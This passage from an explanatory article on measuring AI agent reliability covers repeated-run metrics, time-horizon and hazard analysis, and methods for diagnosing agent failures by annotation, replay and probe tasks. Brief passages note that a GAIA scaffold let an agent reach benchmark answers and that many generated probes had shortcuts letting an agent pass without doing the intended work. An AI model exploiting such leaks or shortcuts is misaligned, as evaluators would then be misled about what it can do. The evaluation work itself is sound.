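Evaluators never know p, so they estimate these measures from a limited number of runs. If an agent passes c of n runs, the usual estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only passes, or C(c, k)/C(n, k). For six passes in eight runs, pass^2 is 15/28, or 0.54. *Bank-World* (2026) uses this method on 25 banking tasks with eight runs each, and also reports how many tasks an agent passed in every run, in only some runs and in none. In one setting, a Gemini model passed no task in every run, 19 in some runs and 6 in none. Claude Opus passed 6 tasks in every run, 11 in some and 8 in none. Opus was more dependable, but Gemini solved more tasks at least once, 19 compared with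 17.

"Never" here means only "not in eight runs". An agent with a 31% chance of solving a task in each run would still fail all eight about 5% of the time. An agent with about a 14% chance would fail 20 out of 20 runs equally often.

### How often real agents repeat their results

The results in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) closely match the two imaginary agents. The researchers ran each model 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing bookings and updating insurance claims. GPT-6 Astra passed 58.3% of its runs and Kimi-K3 passed 57.4%. But Astra solved 46.9% of the tasks all 20 times, while Kimi-K3 did so for only 17.6%. On the tasks that each model did not solve every time, Astra succeeded in about 22% of runs and Kimi-K3 in about 48%.

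Kimi-K3 also solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, which leaves about 31 that it never solved. Those tasks account for only about one in seven of its failed runs. The other failures were on tasks that it solved in other runs, so its single-run score is a poor guide to what it can't do.

Kimi K3 was just as inconsistent in a test of audit work. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) had models try to complete each of 45 audit documents eight times. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 both passed 29% of their runs, but GLM-5.2 passed 16% of the tasks in all eight runs, while Kimi K3 passed no task all eight times.

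A low pass^k can result from occasional failures as well as from the same tasks failing repeatedly. *DMAIC-Bench* reports that 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero on one type of task, and concludes that the failures recur. But an agent that passed two runs out of three on every task would also have a pass^3 of zero. Pass@3 would distinguish these cases, because it would be near zero only if the agents hardly ever succeeded.

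In METR's data, agents are closer to the steady pattern. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examined runs by 26 AI models on 228 tasks, mostly in software. For 83% of model-task pairs, the repeated runs all passed or all failed. A simple statistical model predicted about 60%, assuming that runs are independent and that an agent's chance of success depends only on how long the task takes a person.

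The 60% is well above zero because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given AI model. The simple model predicted mixed results for about 40% of pairs, but only 17% had them. The most likely reason is that two tasks that take a person the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. If an AI model passes half of its runs on one-hour tasks, it may be solving some of those tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

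A capability limit can make every attempt at a task fail, but so can a broken test. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that *Terminal-Bench*'s maintainers repaired some of its command-line tasks and ran the agents again. The pass rate for installing Windows 3.11 rose from 0% to 23%, and no task remained unsolved. The pass rate for writing a program that had to work in both C and Python rose from 5% to 80%.

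Scaffolds can also make an agent fail consistently. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes a scaffold for GAIA, a benchmark of general research tasks, in which a missing software import made the agent fail every task with an Excel file. More runs would have made this look more like a capability limit. The same audit found ways for the agent to access GAIA's answers, including copies online, so consistent success can also be misleading.

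### METR's time-horizon formula

Repeated runs of one task show whether its outcome is stable. To compare outcomes across tasks of different lengths, METR fits a curve. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, had skilled people and AI agents attempt 170 tasks, with about eight runs for each pair of agent and task. Their formula for an agent's chance of success is

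P(success) = σ((log h − log t) × β)

Here t is the time people take to complete the task, calculated as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. The fit gives h, the agent's 50% time horizon, and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero, so the chance of success is 50%.

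With natural logarithms and β = 1, the formula reduces to h/(h + t). An agent with a one-hour horizon would then succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 67% of half-hour tasks, and 33% of two-hour tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, is close to this pattern, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

Across models, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues take this to suggest that models which sometimes succeed at difficult tasks can't reliably do moderately long ones. The unanimous runs complicate that interpretation. A 50% success rate at one hour could come from an agent with an even chance on every one-hour task or from one that reliably solves half of them, and the formula gives both agents the same horizon.

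Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty for AI, and found that difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten.

### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

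Agents usually succeed less often on longer tasks, and how the risk of failure changes during a task can suggest why. If each further minute of work carries the same risk, longer tasks simply offer more chances to fail. If the risk rises, the agent may be struggling with a growing context or with its own earlier errors. If the risk falls, the early steps may be the riskiest, for example because an agent that has understood the task is likely to finish it.

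In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, this risk is called the hazard, which is the rate of failure at a given moment among those that have not yet failed. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant hazard for each minute the task would take a person. An agent's 50% horizon would then be like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 50% of one-hour tasks and 25% of two-hour tasks. In general, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success.

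We would expect a constant hazard if a task were a chain of subtasks with equal and independent risks, and one failure made the whole task fail. Ord thought the fit to METR's data was indirect evidence for this explanation, and a sign that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes. His model predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, which he considered close enough given the noise.

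Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). A new analysis had fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k), where S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t and s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is lower and rises if it is higher. The estimate of k was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that an agent's risk of failure systematically declines during a task.

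A footnote in Ord's 2025 paper had already given another explanation for such a result. Some tasks may carry more risk per minute than others, and averaging over them makes the hazard appear to fall. Suppose the agent has a 0.9 probability of getting through each hour of work on half of all tasks, and a 0.3 probability on the other half.

| Task length | Success on gentle tasks | Success on harsh tasks | Average | Prediction from a single constant hazard |
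|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 9% | 45% | 36% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 3% | 38% | 22% |

The risk of failure stays constant within each task, but the average falls more and more slowly, as it would if agents became safer as they went along. This happens because the agent fails most of the high-risk tasks, so nearly all of its successes on long tasks are on low-risk ones.

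Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this problem is general. If a curve of METR's type has an 80% horizon at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, as Kwa and colleagues generally found, then some mixture of tasks with constant hazards produces exactly that curve, and so does some mixture of tasks in which the hazard rises. Because the two mixtures produce identical curves, a better fit or more tasks wouldn't distinguish them.

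The same holds for the Weibull fits. In Zhao's model, where tasks share a pattern of risk but differ in its overall level, a fitted k of 0.6 shows only that the k within tasks is at least 0.6, so it could be 0.6, 1 or 2. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard and varied their difficulty, the fitted k was 0.53, lower than the value Ord found persuasive. The curve can't establish that the hazard falls, though it can reveal a rising hazard if success drops steeply enough with length.

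### How repeated runs help

Repeated runs can solve this problem, as the gentle and harsh tasks also show. Suppose the agent attempts each one-hour task twice. It succeeds both times on 0.9² = 81% of the gentle tasks and 0.3² = 9% of the harsh ones, an average of 45%, which equals its single-run success rate on two-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, doing one hour of work twice carries the same risk as doing two hours of work once, however much the tasks differ.

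If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour of a two-hour task is riskier than a fresh first hour. Two successes on one-hour tasks are then more likely than one success on a two-hour task. If the hazard falls, they are less likely. Zhao's general result for the Weibull case is

pass^2(t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

To calculate k, an evaluator can therefore find the task length at which a single run succeeds as often as two runs of a one-hour task both succeed.

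| Hazard within a task | k | Single-run task as hard as two one-hour runs |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.5 | 4 hours |
| Constant | 1 | 2 hours |
| Rising | 2 | about 85 minutes |

Zhao applied this method to two public releases of METR's runs. None of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling hazard, and several suggested a rising one for the models with the longest horizons. When Zhao used only pairs of runs from different batches, the 95% intervals lay entirely on the rising side for all five of these models in the older release and for three of five in the newer one. But this result is fragile. In the newer release, it disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao left out tasks whose human completion times were estimated rather than measured.

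The method requires runs of the same task to be independent. Runs that start together might fail together because they share an overloaded server, for example. Zhao compared pairs of runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches and found no clear sign of this, but the test would often have missed a modest effect. The method also requires the mix of gentle and harsh tasks to stay the same as tasks get longer.

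The most doubtful requirement is what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task on its own. Unless this holds, k can't be interpreted as a change in risk during a task. One can't test the assumption with METR's data, because each task has only one length and the data record only whether the agent completed it. As long as success falls with length, one can always fit a single survival curve perfectly to the results by treating every short task as the beginning of a longer one, even if long tasks are harder from their first minute.

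### The same steps inside a longer task

To test the prefix assumption, Zhao built tasks in which every step has a checkable answer. The model receives a starting number and two lists, a and b. At each step it multiplies the current number by the next entry in a and adds the next entry in b. If the number is 3 and the entries are 2 and 1, the result is 7. All results stay between 0 and 9, so the arithmetic never gets harder. The 24-step version of a task is identical to the first 24 steps of its 48-step version.

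Zhao ran four experiments and preregistered the main tests. Each experiment used 100 new tasks, with eight runs per task at each length. The table shows how much less often the models got all the shared first steps right when those steps were part of the longer task.

| Experiment | Model | Task lengths | Drop in accuracy on the shared steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 steps | 15.5 percentage points |
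| Replication, more random output | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 steps | 14.0 points |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 steps | 12.8 points |
| Search for the cause | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 steps | 9.5 points |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 steps | 31.5 points |

In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, compared with 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. The prefix assumption, that making a task longer doesn't change accuracy on its earlier steps, failed in all four experiments. In the last experiment, 69 of gpt-oss-20b's 800 long runs gave no readable answer. Even if all 69 had been correct on the steps shared with the short runs, accuracy on those steps would still have been at least 22.8 points lower in the long runs.

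Some runs separated the effect of input length from that of the amount of work by giving the model the lists for the longer task but asking for only the first half of the results. For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists alone lowered the score by 11.5 points, while asking for more steps had little or no effect. The extra list entries came to just 144 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists lowered the score by 16.9 points, and asking for more steps lowered it by another 11.4. The longer lists also led Qwen3-8B to reason at greater length, so it is unclear whether the model struggled to find the right entry or to manage a longer chain of reasoning.

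Zhao also found that risk rose within the long runs. If it had been constant, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would have been the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the pilot, the actual chance was about 50 percentage points lower than that on average. This comparison uses two points in the same runs, so it doesn't need the prefix assumption. It also counts steps only up to the first wrong answer, so earlier wrong answers can't explain the rise, although mistakes that the model made and corrected while reasoning might have contributed.

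Qwen3-8B could do the later steps. When Zhao presented steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct result of step 24, the error rate returned to that of a short task. An evaluator who saw only the failures in the second half of the long task might have concluded that the model couldn't do those steps. Instead, it had trouble doing them as part of a longer task. A scaffold could sometimes avoid this narrower limit by dividing up the work, provided something checks the intermediate result.

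These were small models doing arithmetic, not agents working with tools, so it is still unclear whether long agent tasks are harder from the start in the same way. They may well be, if they come with longer instructions or more files to read. Benchmark designers could find out by recording whether each run is still on track to succeed at fixed checkpoints, and by building short and long versions of some tasks that begin the same way.

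### Has consistency improved with capability?

If agents failed only at tasks beyond their ability, their outcomes would become more repeatable as they improved. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* with 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 GAIA tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, each task five times. They excluded the 24 airline tasks in which an earlier review had found errors.

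They measured outcome consistency as the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over tasks, where p̂ is the share of a task's runs that passed. A task counts as 1 if all five runs pass or all five fail, 0.36 if four pass, and 0.04 if three pass. The steady agent would score 1. The erratic agent would average 0.2 instead of zero, because five runs split unevenly by chance.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that outcome consistency remains low and has not reliably improved across both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Overall reliability, which also includes how well an agent's confidence matches its results, rose only slightly in two years, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. According to Princeton's tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors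 but no more reliable on GAIA.

The tracker's leaderboard suggests a more favourable answer for outcomes alone. The four most accurate agents, which pass 75% to 80% of their runs, score 0.81 to 0.87 for outcome consistency. The next ten score between 0.55 and 0.73. The least accurate agent, which passes 17%, scores 0.80, presumably because it fails most tasks every time. Consistency therefore seems lowest for agents of middling ability, which have many tasks at the edge of what they can do. Four agents are too few to establish a trend, but low consistency doesn't seem to be a fixed feature of capable models.

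Settings affect all of these scores. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, but some variation remained because small differences in how servers do the calculations can still change a token. At higher temperatures, the agents would probably have been less consistent but more likely to solve a difficult task at least once.

Repeating a task with identical instructions also can't reveal whether a failure depends on the wording. Rabanser and colleagues had a model reword each task's instructions in five ways without changing the meaning. On the leaderboard, agents kept between 76% and 96% of their original accuracy with the new wording. Agents must therefore fail some tasks under one wording that they pass under another, and an agent that has failed a task five times out of five may pass it when the instructions are reworded.

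## How can a diagnosis be checked?

Repeated runs show how often an agent fails a task, but not why. One way to check a diagnosis is to see whether other people who read the same log reach the same conclusion. Another is to change the suspected cause, rerun the task and see whether the agent does better. The first check is easier because it needs only the log, but a rerun is needed to show that the suspected cause made a difference.

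### Agreement between annotators

Suppose two annotators read 100 failed runs and decide whether the agent misread a tool's output in each. Both say yes to 60 runs and no to 20. They split on the other 20, with ten yeses each, so they agree 80% of the time. Some of that agreement would arise by chance. Each annotator said yes to 70 runs, and two people answering at random at that rate would both say yes to 49% of runs (0.7 × 0.7) and both say no to 9% (0.3 × 0.3), for 58% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

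κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) report much higher agreement in *AGENTRX*. They collected 170 failed runs on tasks ranging from customer service to cloud computing incidents. In each run they marked the critical failure, defined as the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover, and assigned it to one of nine categories, such as misinterpreting a tool's output. Three annotators independently labelled 30 of the runs, and kappa for each pair was between 0.87 and 0.93.

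So trained readers can apply these categories consistently. Their agreement doesn't show that the categories identify the true causes, because all three annotators followed the same guidelines and read the same logs. Suppose a log contains an installer's full error message, but the scaffold passed only the first line to the model. All three annotators might wrongly conclude that the agent misread the message, and their kappa would still be 1.

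*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. For each run, three experts labeled the earliest decisive mistake, meaning the first one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They spent 84 hours reading logs but did not rerun the systems to test whether the corrections would have worked. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. They discussed the doubtful cases until everyone agreed, so the final consensus does not show that they reached the same labels independently.

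Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of these runs for *DoVer* and considered the labels of 14 uncertain. In nine of the 14, the agents had tried several plans, each of which could have its own fatal mistake. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step.

Careful readers may also disagree because they define the critical mistake differently. In one Who&When run, the team of agents recovered from the labelled mistake by handing the job to another agent, and failed only after a later step relied on a made-up file path. Barke and colleagues mark the later step as critical.

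### Can software find the decisive step?

Because reading logs takes so long, researchers have tried to automate it. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o search the Who&When logs in three ways: reading everything at once, reading one step at a time, and repeatedly choosing the half that contained the mistake. Reading everything at once was the most accurate way to name the responsible agent, at 53.5%. Reading one step at a time was the most accurate way to find the decisive step, but at only 14.2%. Random guesses, averaged the same way, scored about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step. In logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the labelled steps.

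Some of these misses may come from bad labels. In Ma and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53% of the 15 runs whose labels they trusted and 7% of the 14 whose labels they doubted. But they noticed the labelling problem while comparing models' answers with the labels, so they may have been more likely to doubt labels that the models had missed.

Newer models do somewhat better. *ReCast* (2026) reports that three of them, including GPT-5.6 Luna, found the labelled step in 11% to 32% of runs across Who&When and another benchmark when they read each run step by step.

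Barke and colleagues' system, AgentRx, gives the judging model more evidence. It first writes constraints that each step should satisfy, based on the tools' descriptions, any written policy and the run so far. For example, if an agent tells a customer that 11 T-shirts are available, one constraint checks that number by counting the available shirts in the tool's response. AgentRx then checks the run step by step and passes a list of violations to the judging model, which picks the critical step and its category.

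*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentScope, which diagnoses a failed run from a graph of its steps instead of the raw log. Each node summarises one step's purpose, reasoning, action and result, and links show which steps depend on which. A language model then checks the graph for ten types of failure, such as an action that doesn't match the reasoning before it. AgentScope keeps every candidate cause until the end, then chooses the one that best explains why the run failed.

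The table compares both systems with a plain AI judge on the same runs. The AgentRx figures are the best of several settings, and in some rows the step and category figures come from different settings.

| System and test runs | Critical step found | Category correct | Plain judge: step, category |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRx, 39 customer service runs | 42.7% | 47.0% | 29.9%, 30.8% |
| AgentRx, 42 cloud incidents | 82.5% | 65.9% | 80.2%, 58.7% |
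| AgentRx, 44 web and file tasks | 36.4% | 46.2% | 32.6%, 35.6% |
| AgentRx, 45 runs from older datasets | 61.5% | 59.3% | 51.9%, 46.7% |
| AgentScope, 303 runs with planted faults | 28–31% | 42–46% | 2–4%, 18–21% |

Relative gains make these results look better than they are. Barke and colleagues report that AgentRx improves step accuracy by 75% on average, but that is relative to an adapted Who&When prompt. In customer service, AgentRx more than doubled that prompt's accuracy, from 18.8% to 42.7%, but most of its answers were still wrong. Its gains over the plain judge range from 2 to 13 percentage points. The score on cloud incidents is also high partly because the runs are short, with half having three steps or fewer.

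These errors affect conclusions about an agent's ability. The most common failure in the customer service runs, a third of the total, was that the agent lacked complete information about what the user wanted. AgentRx with its full evidence never identified this category correctly, so its users could blame the agent for failures that the annotators had traced to an incomplete request. In another case, an agent treated a PDF as downloaded when it wasn't, but the judge attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the run much later.

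AgentScope's step accuracy is about eight to sixteen times the plain judge's, mainly because the judge found so few steps. Bi and colleagues planted faults in successful runs, so they knew the right answers without relying on anyone's reading. But the test data also suit AgentScope because the faults come from the same ten types it looks for, and natural failures may not fit those types so well. They also count a category as correct if any of the types the system names is right. On the hand-crafted systems in Who&When, AgentScope found 22% to 26% of the labelled steps, and with GPT-5.1 it did no better overall than reading step by step.

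A judge can also score well without understanding the failure. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites an analysis by Naagarajan and Streif in which always naming the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing test suites. Its accuracy fell to near chance only on failures whose decisive step could be confirmed by replay. To address this problem, *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes scoring the judge only on the runs that such a simple rule gets wrong. If naming the last step is right in 80 of 100 runs, a judge that gets 78 of those 80 and 5 of the other 20 scores 83% overall, but only 25% on the 20 runs where it needed to read the log.

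### Changing one condition and rerunning

An intervention tests the cause directly. The evaluator restarts the run from a saved point, changes one condition, and compares the result with runs continued unchanged from the same point. Each intervention below can support a diagnosis but can also mislead.

| Intervention | If the agent now succeeds | If it still fails | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
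| Supply the missing fact | It can use the fact but had not obtained or kept it | Something else is also missing, or it ignored the fact | The fact may contain the whole diagnosis |
| Give a correct plan | It can carry out the steps, so the trouble was in planning | It has trouble carrying them out | A plan usually contains facts as well as an order of work |
| Clear the history | Something in the record was holding it back | The record was not the main obstacle | Clearing removes useful findings and gives the agent a fresh try |
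| Enlarge the budget | It had too little time or too few tokens | The limit was not the obstacle, at least up to the new budget | A larger budget also allows more lucky guesses |
| Swap the scaffold | The old scaffold contributed to the failure | The model is a likelier cause, if the new scaffold works | Prompts, tools and memory all change together |
| Shorten the task | It can do this part when the part stands alone | The part itself is too hard under these conditions | The shorter task may start after the difficult decision |
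| Test the suspected skill alone | It has the skill but did not use it in the run | It probably lacks the skill under these conditions | The question tells the agent which skill it needs |

An evaluator can avoid giving away the answer by increasing the help in stages, as with the agent in the wrong folder. The evaluator can also add a true but irrelevant fact in some runs. If that fact helps as much as a relevant one, the agent may just have needed an interruption.

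When an intervention changes two things at once, the evaluator can separate their effects by testing the agent with neither change, each alone, and both. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) describes a small scaffold change that helped locate a fault. In 45% to 67% of cases, three models repeated a question that the user had already answered. They stopped when the scaffold showed the agent its own previous question, so the fault lay in what the agent could see.

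Their main experiments concern a habit that is harder to change, asking for clarification when a request is already clear. When told not to ask unnecessary questions, one model, Qwen2.5-3B, asked slightly more of them. An evaluator who tried only that prompt might have concluded that the model couldn't recognise a clear request. But the researchers could tell from the model's internal activity that it represented the request as clear. When they shifted this activity in one direction at a single layer, 97% of the unnecessary questions turned into actions, and the model chose the right object in 95% of those actions. The model had the necessary ability but did not act on it. This kind of test requires access to the model's internals.

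### When a repair proves less than it seems

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests each step of a failed run by trying up to three corrected versions written by a language model. A step counts as causally responsible if at least one corrected version leads to success. The paper reports repairs for 555 of 1,299 failures (43%).

This rule is generous because it allows three tries, which is also why pass@3 is higher than a single-run score. If a run has a 20% chance of succeeding after any replacement, at least one of three tries will succeed 49% of the time, even if the original step did no harm. The language model that writes the corrections is also given information about how the run failed, so its corrections may include part of the answer. Only the programming tasks were checked by running the code. For the other three benchmarks, which account for 354 of the 555 repairs,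 a model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed.

On the programming tasks, asking the model to revise its whole answer fixed 80% of failures, while repairing a single step fixed 41%. Fixing many of those failures therefore didn't require finding the responsible step.

DoVer, a system by Ma and colleagues, splits a failed run at each new plan, proposes a mistake in each part, and edits an instruction or plan at that point. To test each diagnosis, it then continues the run from the edit three times. A diagnosis is validated if at least two of the three runs succeed, and refuted if at least two follow the edited instruction but neither succeed nor make much progress. On the easiest set of tasks, DoVer validated 22 of 63 diagnoses, partly validated 8, and refuted 15. The other 18 were inconclusive, mostly because the agent did not carry out the change.

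One refuted diagnosis was that a web-browsing agent had failed to find a data file. The system told it to open the file, which it had already done, and the run failed again. In an inconclusive case, the agent had to go straight to the bottom of a page but only had a tool for scrolling one screen at a time. After the researchers added the missing tool and improved how the agent read PDFs, DoVer could solve three previously inconclusive cases, in which a gap in the scaffold had looked much like a limit of the agent.

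DoVer's validation rule doesn't account for how often the run would have recovered without the edit. If an unedited continuation succeeds 30% of the time, a useless edit will still pass the two-out-of-three test about 22% of the time. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a better comparison, in which the same agent redoes a step many times and the evaluator measures how the distribution of outcomes changes. For example, if an evaluator suspects step 8, and 12 of 20 runs succeed when the agent redoes it but only 3 of 20 succeed when the original step is kept, then the original choice lowered the chance of success from about 60% to about 15%.

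An intervention can also fail even when the diagnosis is right. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026) gives the example of a tool call with a misspelled argument. Correcting the spelling makes the call work, but may reveal that the agent chose the wrong tool. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) points out that some failures come from errors spread over several steps. In those cases, changing one step at a time may miss the cause.

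All of this requires the evaluator to save the state of the environment as well as the conversation. Ma and colleagues couldn't replay the published Who&When logs because the logs contained only the agents' messages, so they had to collect new failures.

### ProbeAgent: testing a diagnosis on new tasks

A successful repair shows that what was changed mattered in one run. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the same mistake recurs in other tasks. Its system builds new tests, called probes, from benchmark tasks that the agent has failed. Each probe has a working environment, an instruction, a program that grades the result, and a reference solution.

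Before ProbeAgent uses a probe, it checks that the reference solution passes and that doing nothing fails. It also inspects the grading program, and a separate AI reviewer looks for missing instructions, leaked answers and shortcuts. In 1,451 rounds of building probes, running the solutions eliminated 349 candidates. The reviewer then rejected 638 of the remaining 1,102, which suggests that a working reference solution is poor evidence that a test is sound. The most common flaw was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work.

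If the agent fails a valid probe, a language model proposes an explanation with four parts: the wrong or missing action, the stage of the task, the condition that triggered the error, and a correction. ProbeAgent then builds "sibling" tasks that keep the trigger but change the surroundings. For example, if an agent analyses a spreadsheet but stops before saving its report, a sibling task might be to query a database and save the result in a different format.

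The same agent attempts the sibling tasks, and an AI judge decides whether the error recurred in each. If at least three siblings are tested, ProbeAgent calls the error "agent behavior" when it recurs in at least two-thirds of them, task-specific when it recurs in none, and weak when the recurrence rate is in between.

The system proposed 239 explanations and tested 119 within its budget:

| Result | Explanations |
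|---|---|
| Recurred in at least two-thirds of siblings | 20 |
| Recurred in some, but fewer | 26 |
| Recurred in none | 48 |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 |

Only 20 of the 94 explanations with enough siblings met the standard, and 48 never recurred, so it is risky to generalise from one convincing log. Those 48 may still have been right about the original run. The error may have been occasional, or the new tasks may have lacked whatever triggered it.

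The standard is also fairly easy to meet, because one recurrence in any attempt counts for the whole sibling. An error that occurs in 30% of runs will appear at least once in three attempts 66% of the time, and in at least two of three siblings about 73% of the time. So "agent behavior" can describe a mistake that the agent usually avoids. Recurrence also doesn't show that the agent is unable to avoid the mistake, because ProbeAgent doesn't apply its proposed correction in these tests. An agent that repeatedly fails to save its reports might save them after a reminder.

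ProbeAgent then groups failures by cause. It converts each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and links explanations that are very similar. A language model decides whether to link many of the borderline pairs. These links can chain unrelated failures together, so each group's members must also be more similar to one another on average than any member is to a failure outside the group. Without this rule, 650 of 961 failures ended up in one group. Finally, a language model writes a description that must fit every member and exclude the most similar failures outside the group.

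Across 22 combinations of model and scaffold, 1,244 failures formed 565 groups, of which 536 received a valid description. The groups make useful distinctions. In an earlier set of 961 failures, 264 would have fallen under "incomplete work", but ProbeAgent divided them among 163 groups, separating agents that planned an action without taking it from those that never stopped researching. However, 361 of the 565 groups contain only one failure, so they don't yet show a pattern. Only 33 groups have evidence from sibling tests that meets the standard for agent behaviour, and 404 have no linked sibling test.

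Huang and colleagues had two people check the descriptions of 30 failures. On average, the annotators accepted 90% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83% of similar but wrong ones. This shows the descriptions mostly fit the logs, but the annotators did not test what caused the failures. GPT-5.6 built and reviewed the probes, explained the failures and judged the matches, so one blind spot could affect every stage. The researchers also inspected 20 of the finished environments by hand and found that six had a wrong expected answer or an unclear output format.

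### A worked example

This invented example combines these methods on a small scale. An agent must fix an online shop that charges £20 for an order that should cost £18. It corrects the code that calculates the discount and runs the test, which still reports £20. It then runs the test nine more times without changing anything. The test loads an older, installed copy of the program, so the agent's edit has had no effect.

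The evaluator first looks for faults in the test. The reference solution, which edits the code and reinstalls the program, passes 20 times out of 20. Doing nothing fails every time, and so does editing without reinstalling. The test is therefore stable, so rerunning it can't help. A colleague confirms that the agent has permission to reinstall the program and that the test prints the location of the file it loads. The evaluator also checks that this output reached the model, which rules out the most obvious spurious failure.

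Next, the evaluator collects 20 new runs, of which 3 pass. Two annotators look for loops, where the agent runs the tests three or more times in a row with no change in between. They agree that 12 runs contain a loop and 6 don't, and each finds a loop in one run where the other finds none, which gives a kappa of 0.78. After discussion, they settle on 13 runs with loops, including one that passed. In the five failed runs without loops, the agent kept rewriting the discount code, which was already correct. The loop may therefore be only one response to an obstacle that all the failed runs shared.

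The evaluator writes down three competing explanations before intervening. The agent may be copying its earlier commands, which is a known cause of looping. It may be unable to discover that the test uses another copy of the program, or it may be able to discover this but not consider it while working. The evaluator then saves ten of the failed runs just after the second identical test result and continues each twice under every condition.

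| Condition | Continuations that pass | Continuations that loop |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Earlier test runs summarised, not quoted | 3 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Reminder to find out why before rerunning | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Instruction to list five possible reasons and test each | 14 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Told that the test loads an installed copy | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Summarising the record removes most of the loops, so copying helped to sustain them, but the agent still fails. The reminder also reduces looping without clearly increasing passes. Even if it had no effect, a gap as large as the one between 2 and 5 passes would occur about 40% of the time. When the agent is told which copy the test loads, it nearly always fixes the problem, but this reveals the diagnosis, so the result shows only that the agent can reinstall a program.

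The instruction to list reasons is more informative because it contains nothing about this bug, yet with it the agent usually finds the cause. The list also makes the agent write more, which could itself help, so the evaluator gives another 20 continuations the same extra budget without the instruction. Only 3 pass. The evidence now favours the third explanation, that the agent can discover that its edit is not in use but rarely considers this unless it has to think of several causes.

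Two continuations of one saved run are not fully independent, so the evaluator repeats the comparison with fresh runs. When the opening prompt includes the instruction, 15 of 20 runs pass, compared with 3 originally.

So far the diagnosis rests on one task. The evaluator builds ten new tasks in which an edit has no effect for some other reason, such as a settings file that overrides it. Ten more contain ordinary bugs, where the first edit takes effect but doesn't fully fix the problem. The evaluator writes down a prediction for each set, then has the agent attempt every task five times with the instruction and five times without it.

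| New tasks | Prediction | Passes without the instruction | Passes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit has no effect | Under 30% without, over 60% with | 11 of 50 (22%) | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| Ordinary bugs | Over 60% either way | 35 of 50 (70%) | 37 of 50 (74%) |

Both predictions hold. If the agent had also done badly on the ordinary bugs, its problem would have been broader than the one diagnosed. If the instruction had not helped on the new tasks, it might have worked on the first one only because of something peculiar to that task. The results are evidence against a capability limit in finding such faults, although the agent will keep failing in the same way under its usual prompt.

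If a prediction had failed, the evaluator could have revised the diagnosis, but would then have needed new tasks to test the revision. Zavattari and colleagues took a similar approach when they tried to predict which models would respond to a particular retraining method. Their first prediction rule failed on a new model family, and so did its replacement. They had agreed beforehand to stop there, so they reported both failures and did not fit a third rule.

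## Do agents fail differently as they become more capable?

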